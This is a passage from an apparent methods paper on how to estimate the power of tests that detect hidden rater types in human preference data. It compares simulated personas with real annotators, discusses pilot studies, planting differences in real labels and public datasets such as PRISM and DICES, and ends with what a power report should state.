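A model that knows nothing about the person is almost as accurate as the twin (0.734 versus 0.748), so the twin's accuracy is weak evidence that it captures an individual. This is harder to see in relative accuracy, which divides raw accuracy by how accurately people reproduce their own answers. The second set of twins had a raw accuracy of 72% in the earlier test, which implies that people reproduced their own answers with about 82% accuracy. Dividing the uninformed model's accuracy by 82% would give a relative accuracy of 90%, although the two tests used different questions. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but no configuration raised the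 average correlation above 0.232.

We can infer even less about detection power from a match on averages. For example, consider the excess-variance test from the last section, run on 500 raters who judge two pairs each. In all three populations below, the longer response wins half the time.

| Population | Variance of one choice | Correlation between a rater's two choices | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
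| One type, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 5% (false alarms) |
| Two equal types, 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 23% |
| Two equal types, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.64 | over 99% |

The variance of a forced choice is *p*(1 − *p*), so it matches whenever the average does. The average agreement between two raters is also 50% in every row. But in the last row, raters of the same type agree 82% of the time and raters of different types 18%, compared with 52% and 48% in the middle row. Detectors for rater-linked data depend on these correlations, which don't show up in the average choice or the average agreement. On a rating scale, the variance can differ even when the average matches. For example, twins who all answer 4 have the same average as people who split evenly between 1 and 7, but no variance.

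Suchecki and Florès cite two examples from 2026. When C. Wang simulated respondents to the European Social Survey, naming the country raised the median correlation between simulated and actual country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, but recovery of individual answers remained negligible. Kumagae and Kaneko compared whole sets of answers from six language models with those of people in two US surveys. The models covered the range of real respondents less well than a program that drew each answer independently from the human distribution for that question. That program matched every human average but produced no correlation between a simulated person's answers.

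### Too little variety within a group

Flattening means portraying the members of a group as more alike than they are. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argued in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that the way developers train language models makes flattening likely. They found flattening in four models, using studies with 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities.

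Suchecki and Florès measured the difference between simulated and human disagreement. They used 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and gave two language models each person's attributes, including country and personal values. The models then answered 15 attitude questions that the person had also answered. The researchers calculated how much of the variance in the answers the attributes could predict. The table shows variance as a share of the human total, with the second and third rows calculated from the paper's figures.

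| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the persona | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Variance left over | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Total variance | 1 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Effective dimensions | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

The models' answers varied less overall than people's, but the persona accounted for a far larger share of the variation. A model's answer correlated at 0.59 or 0.55 with the estimated average answer of people with that profile, but at only 0.28 or 0.26 with the answer of the actual person the profile described.

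This overstates the power of a test that compares groups defined by their personas, such as an oracle test. The number of raters such a test needs is roughly proportional to the leftover variance divided by the explained variance. That ratio is 4.2 for people and about 0.4 for both models, so a sample size based on these personas would be about a tenth of the number of human raters needed.

It is less clear whether personas have more or less than people for a detector to find if it looks for any stable difference between raters, because that depends on how consistently people repeat their answers. The variance left over among people includes personal opinions that the profile does not predict, and such a detector could find those too. Asking a model the same question again added variation equal to only 12% of the human leftover, or about 0.10. If that holds for both models, their stable variance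 is about 0.79 and 0.54. The human figure would be 0.8 if people's repeated answers correlated at 0.8, and 0.5 if they correlated at 0.5.

The last row of the table gives the effective dimensions, the number of independent patterns in the answers. For 15 questions, this ranges from 1 if they are all versions of the same question to 15 if they are unrelated. If the researchers calculated it from correlations, the typical correlation between two questions is about 0.20 among people and 0.37 among the simulated personas. One answer therefore predicts a persona's other answers more accurately than a person's, so a method that sorts raters into two or three types will do better on personas than on people.

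Flattening can also hide a planted type. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's in 154 of 164 outcomes. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) reports that personas perform poorly on rare and idiosyncratic answers. If an experimenter plants a type with a 5% share by describing an unusual person, the resulting raters may answer much like everyone else, which would make the detector seem weaker than it is.

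### How much the stated traits explain

A person's profile predicts their survey attitudes better than it predicts their annotation labels. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined ten datasets in which people with known traits judged texts for toxicity, politeness, irony and similar qualities. The traits explained at most 10.6% of the variance in the labels. Differences between the texts explained far more, up to about 70%.

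Rater types cannot explain the variance between texts, so the fairer comparison excludes it. On the paper's figures, traits explain roughly 1% to 15% of the remaining variance. These shares can be converted directly into planted effect sizes. If two equally common types account for 1% of the variance on an evenly split pair, they pick *a* with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. At 15%, the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31. At 70%, about the share of the models' own variance that personas explained in the European survey, they are 0.92 and 0.08. A power study with types that far apart would greatly overestimate the chance of finding demographic types among annotators.

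Hu and Collier also provide some of the best evidence for simulation. They had language models predict answers to 21 questions from a survey on the 2012 US presidential election. Some answers were closely tied to people's traits, which explained 72% of the variance in votes, and others hardly at all. One of the best models captured 81% of the variance that a linear regression fitted to the human answers could explain. But where traits explained less than 10% of the variance, as they do in most annotation datasets, even the best models made little use of them.

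For labelling tasks, personas may therefore differ too little from one another. In the ten datasets, the text and the recorded traits together left between 25% and 70% of the variance unexplained. Some of this is noise, but some may be stable, unrecorded differences in taste. Personas built from the recorded traits would lack these differences, so a method that detects any stable difference between raters would show less power on personas than on people.

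Adding a persona also affects some questions much more than others. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on more than 70,000 answers by US respondents to the World Values Survey. Personas did not clearly improve the overall match with people's answers, and in many cases made it significantly worse. Most questions hardly changed, but a few questions and some underrepresented groups showed large distortions. Two planted types might therefore differ strongly on a handful of pairs for reasons unrelated to the people they represent.

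An experimenter cannot reliably weaken a type by deleting an attribute from its description. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the most influential attribute for each question, the second most influential took over in 13 of 15 cases. Withholding the top three removed only about half of the variation that the persona explained.

### Inconsistency within one rater

People contradict themselves more than most simulated raters do. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 683 cases in PRISM where one annotator had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

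The models in Suchecki and Florès's study were far steadier than people, as the 12% figure shows. If people reverse a settled choice 20% of the time and personas do so 2% of the time, the persistent disagreement τ between two opposite camps is 0.36 among the people and 0.92 among the personas. Testing a detection method on the personas would therefore overstate its power on human data.

Human inconsistency also skews in one direction, which random reversals in a simulation do not reproduce. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency favours permissive judgements.

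Part of the link may come from the rating scale. Suppose two annotators would both rate a set of prompts 90, but one answers at random on 30% of them, and those random answers average 50. That annotator's mean falls to 78, even though the two have the same values. A detector could report them as a strict type and a permissive type. This is the false alarm from careless raters described earlier, and a null population in which everyone errs equally often would not reproduce it.

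Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency. Describing a person in more detail is therefore unlikely to make a persona inconsistent in the way people are.

Question format also causes inconsistency. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators from a graduate course judge responses from HH-RLHF. The annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 on one occasion, and on another chose the better of two responses or neither. An annotator's verdicts in the two formats matched 60% of the time, about as often as two different annotators' verdicts matched within the same format (59% for choices and 54% for scores).

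The right amount of noise for simulated raters may depend on whether they give scores or choose between pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no clear difference in agreement between the two formats. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, found more agreement with choices when 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in both formats. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for pairwise choices and 0.697 for ratings. An experimenter who sets the noise level from ratings, such as those in PRISM, may therefore make simulated raters too erratic when they compare pairs, and underestimate power.

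Scripted raters also differ from people in that they nearly always have a preference. In Metcalf and colleagues' first round of feedback, the scripted labeller never declared a tie, while the crowd had only a weak preference on most pairs. Forcing people to choose on such pairs would add labels that have little to do with their tastes. Estimates of a detection method's power from a labeller without ties would again be too high.

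### What people disagree about

Planted types disagree because they value responses differently. Human disagreement can come from the annotators, but also from ambiguous or poor data and from how researchers set up the task (*Beyond Consensus*, 2026).

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes in two sets of human preference data, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in the first and 24% in the second, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. These were among the most common:

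| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the text, without asking the annotators or having them judge the pairs again. A dispute about length is persistent disagreement if some annotators always want short answers, but not if they waver over how much detail the particular question needs.

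Human and simulated disagreements also differ in whether their causes carry over from one pair to the next. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user asks the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One response introduces itself as a server, and the other displays a command prompt. Knowing how a rater interpreted this request is little help in predicting how the same rater would interpret an ambiguous request for a poem. Planted types usually apply one rule to every pair, which makes it easier to connect each rater's choices across pairs.

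In the excess-variance example, with 20 raters and 50 labels each, the test had 99% power to detect types that picked the longer response with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If length decides people's choices in this way on only 40% of pairs, and every rater is equally likely to pick either response on the rest, the overall probabilities become 0.54 and 0.46, and power falls to about 24%.

Simulated raters may also disagree on different pairs than people do. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared their annotators with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, treating the response to which a model assigned the higher probability as its choice. How much two models disagreed on a pair correlated at only about 0.1 with how much two people did. Asking the models directly which pairs were hard to judge did not predict human disagreement any better. However, each pair had only two human annotators,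 so human disagreement on a single pair is a very noisy measure. Even when the same people judged in the two formats, their patterns of disagreement correlated at only 0.2. The models are also small by current standards.

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of a detector on human data. They trained the mean-and-variance version of DPL on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and used its output to find the pairs that strongly divided annotators. They measured success by the probability that a divisive pair receives a higher score than a pair people agree on, so guessing gives 0.5. DPL reached 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2. A version that also learned from ties and the strength of each preference reached 0.62 and 0.58.

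On the planted line population, by contrast, DPL gave wide distributions to exactly the responses that the hidden coin affected. Its poor result on human data does not prove that people's disagreement is undetectable. DPL predicted only 53% and 57% of the human choices correctly, against 65% or more for most other models, so it may have fitted these data badly. Three to five annotators per pair are also too few to establish which pairs divide people. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that success on a clean planted population will transfer to human data.

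### Errors shared by raters on one base model

A hundred personas run on one language model share its knowledge, habits and mistakes. Peng and colleagues tested digital twins, which are personas that each represent a real person. The twins' answers differed from those of the same model without a persona by an average of 17.5% of the scale, and from those of the people they represented by 25.2%. In some studies, the twins showed perfect knowledge where people did not. They also tended to be more accepting of technology, such as hiring by algorithm.

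Instructions may not remove such tendencies. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on five toxic-language datasets, each with its own definition of the concept. An improved prompt corrected only 34.8% of the labelling mistakes that models made under a basic prompt, and high-confidence mistakes were the hardest to correct. A persona is a different kind of instruction, but it also has to overcome the model's existing tendencies.

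A language model can also favour one side when it judges responses that people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues had a model compare pairs of responses, with ties allowed. It picked a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs that divided people and on 73% of the pairs where people agreed on a winner. When annotators disagreed over whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse, the model favoured the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

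A leaning shared by all simulated personas makes their types harder to detect. Suppose two equally common types have utilities for compliance of +1 and −1 relative to refusal. They choose compliance with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, which gives τ = 0.21. If the base model adds 2 to every persona's utility for compliance, the probabilities become 0.95 and 0.73, and τ falls to 0.05. The persona descriptions differ as much as before, but the simulation now underestimates a method's power to detect types among people who hold those values without the shared leaning.

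Shared errors also limit what additional personas can contribute. If the errors of any two raters on a pair correlate at ρ, the average of *n* raters is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

When ρ = 0.2, a set of 100 personas provides about as much information as five independent raters. An experimenter who uses them to estimate how people would split on each pair could be confidently wrong, and generating more labels would barely help.

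A second base model is a weaker check than it appears, because different models make similar choices. Dsouza and Kovatchev measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near matches. People choosing between responses agreed at about 0.4, while the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which come from different developers, agreed at above 0.8. The versions trained to follow instructions still agreed at 0.75. If personas A and B differ in the same way under both models, the cause could be a stereotype the two models share.

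People also share errors. In Metcalf and colleagues' experiment, agreement among the crowd, measured by a multi-rater kappa, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Yet the robots trained on human labels fell behind in that last round. The crowd may have agreed more on judgements that did not help the robots, or its idea of good walking may have differed from the scripted reward. Either way, a simulation that gives every human rater independent errors would miss this pattern, and a population of personas on one model would exaggerate it.

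## Applying a simulated power figure to human raters

A simulated power figure applies better to human raters when the simulation is partly based on human data. Estimates from a small pilot study can replace guesses about how raters behave. An experimenter can also plant a known difference in existing human labels, or hide a recorded variable about the raters from the detector, and then check whether the detector finds it.

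### Settings from a human pilot

The power of the excess-variance test depends on how much raters differ, how often a rater changes an answer, how lopsided the pairs are, and how many labels each rater gives. The experimenter sets the number of labels but has to estimate the rest.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* shows how to do this for studies that compare AI systems. The researchers took six sets of human ratings of machine-written text, with 15 to 176 raters each, and fitted mixed-effects models, which divide the variation in ratings among raters, items and leftover noise. They then simulated new studies with two groups of settings typical of their results. The table gives the standard deviations on a scale from 0 to 1.

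| Source of variation | Low-variance setting | High-variance setting |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' general leniency | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Raters' liking for one system over the other | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| General quality of items | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Difference between the systems from item to item | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Leftover noise | 0.16 | 0.26 |

A common design at the time, three raters for each of 100 items, had less than 80% power in the high-variance setting unless the systems differed by 0.2 or more. Even in the low-variance setting, it was too weak to detect a difference of 0.05.

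A study of rater types can borrow the method but not the labels "high" and "low", because differences in raters' preferences are a nuisance when comparing systems but are what the detector is meant to find. The variance in raters' preferences is about 6% of the leftover variance in the low setting and 18% in the high one, so types would be easier to detect in the high-variance setting. The pessimistic case for a detector combines a small spread between raters (0.04) with large leftover noise (0.26), which lowers the ratio to about 2%.

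For forced choices, the same paper suggests a logistic version of the model. In the length example, the log-odds of picking the longer response would be the sum of an overall lean, the rater's own lean and an effect of the pair. The spread of the raters' leans determines the distance between the planted types, and the spread of the pair effects determines how lopsided the pairs are. Unless raters judge the same pair more than once, this model cannot separate wavering from a rater's stable but unusual opinion of one pair.

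The pilot should therefore ask raters to judge some pairs twice, in separate sessions to make them less likely to remember their first answers. Comparing disagreement within and between raters gives the average persistent disagreement, τ. If 100 raters each repeat 20 pairs, the standard error of this average is about 0.02, which is small enough to detect strongly divided raters. But types that pick the longer response with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have a τ of only 0.04, about twice the standard error.

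Estimating τ for each pair separately would take far more data. Saravanan and colleagues derive sample sizes that guarantee choosing the right response to disagreement, which may be to average it out, personalise or ask further. For one pair whose τ and share of undecided answers both lie 0.13 from the cut-off, as in part of their simulation, a 95% guarantee requires about 9,100 repeat pairs and 36,000 anonymous labels. The formula is conservative, so smaller samples will often be enough, but a pilot is better used to estimate averages over many pairs.

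The 20% inconsistency rate that Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM pools all annotators, but the median annotator's rate was 56%. People with many consistent pairs presumably pull the overall figure down. A simulation should therefore draw a separate error rate for each rater instead of giving everyone the average. The rate also depends on the content, so a pilot on small talk is a poor guide to a study of political questions. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed every inconsistency on generic content, such as greetings, to the absence of a real preference, while value-laden content mostly produced judgements made up on the spot.

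Estimating how lopsided the pairs are requires several raters per pair. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares preferences for spoken and written responses, found that averages from three or four raters per item were moderately reliable. With about nine raters, reliability reached 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text, where 1 means no error.

### How sensitive power is to the pilot's errors

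A pilot leaves a wide range of plausible effect sizes. Suppose 50 raters give 20 labels each, and half the raters pick the longer response with probability 0.6 and the other half with probability 0.4. The variance between raters is 0.01, but its estimate from the pilot has a standard error of about 0.004. The result would be compatible with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, or of 0.63 and 0.37.

Planning for the single best estimate is therefore risky, and more so if the experimenter goes ahead only when the pilot difference is significant. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* warns that significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate the true effect.

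The next table shows how power changes if the types are closer together than expected. Moving them from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.55 and 0.45 halves their distance from 0.5 and so quarters the variance between raters, from 0.01 to 0.0025. All rows assume 100 raters and a 5% false-alarm rate. The power figures are approximate calculations, not published results.

| Types | Labels per rater | Inflation of Q | Power |
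|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 10 | 1.36 | 77% |
| 0.6 and 0.4, with 10% of labels reversed at random | 10 | 1.23 | 48% |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 10 | 1.09 | 16% |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 19 | 1.18 | 34% |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 40 | 1.39 | 78% |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 67 | 1.66 | 98% |

A study planned for 77% power would have 16% if the types were half as far from 0.5. To restore the power, each rater would have to give about 40 labels instead of 10, for a total of 4,000. At 10 labels each, the study would need about 1,350 raters and 13,500 labels.

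Asking each person for forty labels is realistic, because *Same Words, Different Judgments* found no loss of quality in rating sessions of up to an hour. The rows with 19 and 67 labels match the median number of comparisons per person in PRISM and in Community Alignment, a newer dataset described below. Both rows are optimistic because they assume that every comparison involves the characteristic on which the types differ.

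### Planting a difference in human labels

Even a well-calibrated simulation simplifies how people choose. An experimenter can keep more of the human behaviour by starting from real labels, each linked to the rater who gave it, and changing only some of them.

One way is to pick 30% of the raters at random and reverse their labels on one kind of pair, such as pairs that differ greatly in length. The experimenter then knows who belongs to the planted type and on which pairs it differs. Reversing only a fraction *f* of these labels makes the difference smaller. If people pick the longer response with probability *p*, the planted type picks it with probability:

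*p* + *f*(1 − 2*p*)

With *p* = 0.7, reversing every label gives 0.3, and reversing half of them gives 0.5. With *p* = 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 whatever *f* is. Reversing labels therefore plants no effect on average if people as a whole don't prefer longer or shorter responses.

For evenly split pairs, the experimenter can overwrite labels instead. The program picks a random 20% of each group's labels and changes them to favor the longer response in one group and the shorter response in the other. If both groups originally chose the longer response at a rate of 0.5, their rates become 0.6 and 0.4, and 80% of the labels still come from humans.

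Human raters already differ before any types are planted, so a detector may report types for reasons unrelated to the planted ones. Shuffling rater identities within each pair, as in the permutation test, removes most of this problem because it keeps each pair's text and votes and breaks only the link between one rater's choices across pairs.

The experimenter can run the detector on many shuffled versions of the labels to count false alarms, then plant a difference in each version and count detections. Planting the same difference in the unshuffled labels shows whether real differences between people make the planted difference easier or harder to detect. For a fair comparison, the experimenter should also record how often the detector reports types in the unshuffled labels with nothing planted.

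Shuffling votes within each pair gives a valid null if the raters who judged that pair are interchangeable. Besides the conditions given earlier (several raters per pair, and one judgement of each pair per rater), it matters which raters judged which pairs. If only Italians judged some pairs and only Americans judged others, shuffling only moves Italian votes to other Italians and American votes to other Americans, so a difference between the countries remains. A detector that reports this difference has not raised a false alarm. Shuffling also removes the effects of tiredness or practice within a session, so a detector may mistake these effects for types in the original data.

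### Hiding a recorded variable

Planted differences in human labels still follow a rule that the experimenter invented. A harder test uses a difference that the experimenter didn't create. The experimenter takes a variable that the dataset records about the raters or the task, such as country, instructions or labelling criterion, and withholds it until the detector has finished.

The experimenter first checks whether the recorded groups differ at all on the pairs in question, and can use the two-sample test by Rastogi and colleagues with the groups visible. If the test finds no difference in a large sample, the variable is useless for measuring power. If it finds one, the experimenter hides the variable, draws many smaller samples of raters, runs the detector on each and counts how often it reports hidden context.

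If the detector also sorts raters into groups, the experimenter can then reveal the variable and compare it with the detector's groups. This comparison needs a chance level. The detector's groups have no names, so the experimenter matches them to the recorded groups in whichever way fits best, which raises the agreement expected by chance. With 20 raters in two groups, random sorting would match the recorded variable for 59% of raters on average, not 50%. For any other design, the experimenter can find the chance level by shuffling the variable among raters and repeating the matching.

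A detector can group raters correctly even when its groups match a recorded variable poorly. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India which chatbot responses they preferred. The responses differed in values, for example between religious tradition and a secular outlook. These values explained little of the variation between countries, although people within each country differed substantially. A detector could therefore correctly separate traditional from secular raters in all five countries and still match the country variable no better than chance.

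The experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning instructions at random. In a new study, half of the raters could receive guidelines that favour brief answers, and the other half guidelines that favour detail. Apart from chance differences, the groups should then differ only in their instructions. The experimenter can also vary the strength of the wording to obtain several effect sizes. However, the result applies to differences in instructions, and people's own tastes may be less uniform.

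### Human datasets for these tests

Three public datasets contain rater identifiers and recorded traits, but their designs suit different tests.

The PRISM dataset, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. DICES, the safety ratings dataset by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), has a second part with 990 conversations, in addition to the 350 mentioned earlier. Zhang, Milli and colleagues followed their survey with Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons in which people chose the best of four responses.

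| | Community Alignment | PRISM | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 3,603 in five countries | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 123 in the US, 104 after quality checks | 173 in the US and India |
| Judgement | Best of four responses | Score from 1 to 100 | Safe, unsafe or unsure | Safe, unsafe or unsure |
| Amount per rater | Median of 67 comparisons | Median of 19 comparisons | All 350 conversations | Part of the set |
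| Overlap between raters | At least 10 raters on 2,582 prompts | Only by coincidence | Complete | 60 to 70 raters per conversation |
| Planned repeats | None described | None, but some occur by chance | None described | None described |
| Recorded traits | Country, age, gender, ethnicity, education, politics | Detailed profile and stated preferences | Age, gender, ethnicity | Country, gender and others |

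DICES-350 is the easiest dataset to resample, because every rater judged every conversation. An experimenter can draw 20 raters and 50 conversations thousands of times, with or without a planted difference. But its labels concern safety, and a detector may behave differently on choices between two helpful answers. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 raters, some of whom had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. Such careless raters could trigger a detector if they were left in the data.

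Community Alignment is the best of the three for choices between chatbot responses. Shuffling works on the prompts that at least 10 people judged, and the many labels per person help methods that link choices by the same rater. Country is hard to hide, however, because 66% of the comparisons are not in English and the language reveals the country. Some Indian annotators worked in English, so an experimenter could compare them with the Americans if both groups judged the same responses.

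How preference data is collected also affects how far a result carries over. Zhang, Milli and colleagues trained their annotators, removed more than 350 people who failed repeated attention checks, and told annotators to follow only their own opinions. If a company screens its raters less and gives them a detailed rubric, its data will probably have more careless labels and smaller differences in taste, both of which reduce power.

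PRISM has the most detailed rater profiles, but participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same thing. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this freedom complicates controlled experiments and limits statistical power. The prompts also reveal raters' traits. Older participants, for example, asked more about elections and travel.

Some prompts recur in PRISM. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists, or something almost identical. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences differed even when the question was the same. Such clusters are useful for exploring possible types but too small for estimating power. Researchers can convert the scores into pairwise choices, but four scores from one person yield up to six pairs, which are not independent, and a simulation has to reproduce that dependence.

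None of the three includes planned repeats, so an experimenter who needs to estimate how inconsistent individual raters are will usually have to run a pilot.

### Responses that are too alike

Differences in what people want show up in their choices only if the candidate responses differ in a relevant way. Suppose one user wants religious comfort after a bereavement and another wants secular advice. If both responses are secular, the users will choose between them on other grounds, and no detector can recover the difference.

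Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that ordinary chatbot responses often have this defect. They had 21 language models answer the survey's everyday questions and classified the answers by the values they expressed. In English, the answers clustered around secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four responses independently, on average only 15% of these sets of four included one that expressed traditional values.

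The researchers then asked a single model to write four responses together that represented diverse values. Traditional values now appeared in 60% of the sets, although the instruction did not mention them. The researchers call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

A rough calculation shows how much the share of pairs that offer a real contrast could affect detection. Suppose two types of rater pick the more traditional response with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 when a pair offers a real contrast, and choose at random otherwise. If 15% of pairs offer a contrast, their overall probabilities are 0.56 and 0.44. If 60% do, the probabilities are 0.74 and 0.26, and the variance between raters is 16 times as large, although the raters' values are the same in both cases.

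Zhang, Milli and colleagues also ran an experiment with known preferences. They replaced the human labels on PRISM's prompts with choices by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to favour one value at a time, and trained chatbots on these choices with several standard methods. They then compared how strongly the trained and untrained chatbots expressed the favoured value. With PRISM's original responses, the trained chatbots expressed it more strongly only slightly more often than chance. With responses written to be diverse, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the labels and judged the results, and the experiment tested learning, not the detection of types. Still, both sets of labels contained the preferences, and the choice of responses largely determined whether the chatbots learned them.

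A negative report on a dataset of similar responses is therefore weak evidence that the raters agree. PRISM's later turns are especially unpromising, because both responses come from the same model and Kirk and colleagues found smaller differences between their scores. The first turn is a better choice because its responses come from up to four different models.

Diverse responses create the opposite risk, as PERSONA's tailored responses did. Community Alignment uses diverse responses by design, so a detector may have much higher power on its data than on a company's ordinary chatbot data. Such responses are most useful for finding out whether people differ at all.

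### What to report

Readers can judge whether a power figure applies to their own raters only if they know how it was obtained, but published studies often omit basic details. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* surveyed human evaluations from a 2019 language-technology conference and found that 34% of the rating experiments did not state the number of ratings per item and 28% did not state the number of raters. Only one of the surveyed papers reported a power analysis.

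For a detector of rater types, a report should give:

- the claim under test, the null populations and the false-alarm rate on each;
- the number of raters, labels per rater and raters per pair, and how raters received their pairs;
- each type's share, its choice probabilities and the amount of noise;
- how the experimenter produced and selected the responses, and how often the types disagree before and after any filtering;
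- whether each setting comes from a pilot, published data or assumption, with the power at both ends of its plausible range;
- the number of simulated datasets and failed runs, together with the code and, where privacy allows, the anonymised labels.

The wording of the conclusion should match the evidence behind it. The table gives an example for each kind.

| Evidence | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|
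| Simulated raters with assumed settings | "The test detects types of 0.6 and 0.4 in 77% of datasets if raters choose as specified." |
| Simulation with settings from a pilot | "For raters like those in the pilot, power is between 16% and 77% across the plausible effect sizes we tested." |
| Difference planted in human labels | "The test detects a planted difference of this size among the real pairs and votes in this dataset." |
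| Recorded variable hidden, then revealed | "The test detects the difference between these two groups of people on these pairs." |
| Positive report on new human data, with a valid null | "These raters differ in a stable way, for reasons the test does not identify." |

A negative result should also be reported with an effect size. With 100 raters and 40 labels each, the excess-variance test would almost certainly detect types of 0.6 and 0.4, so a negative result is good evidence against them. The test's power falls to about 78% for types of 0.55 and 0.45, and to about 25% for types of 0.53 and 0.47. A fair summary of a negative result is therefore "We found no evidence of types as far apart as 0.6 and 0.4, but cannot rule out smaller differences." The result does not establish that the raters share the same preferences.
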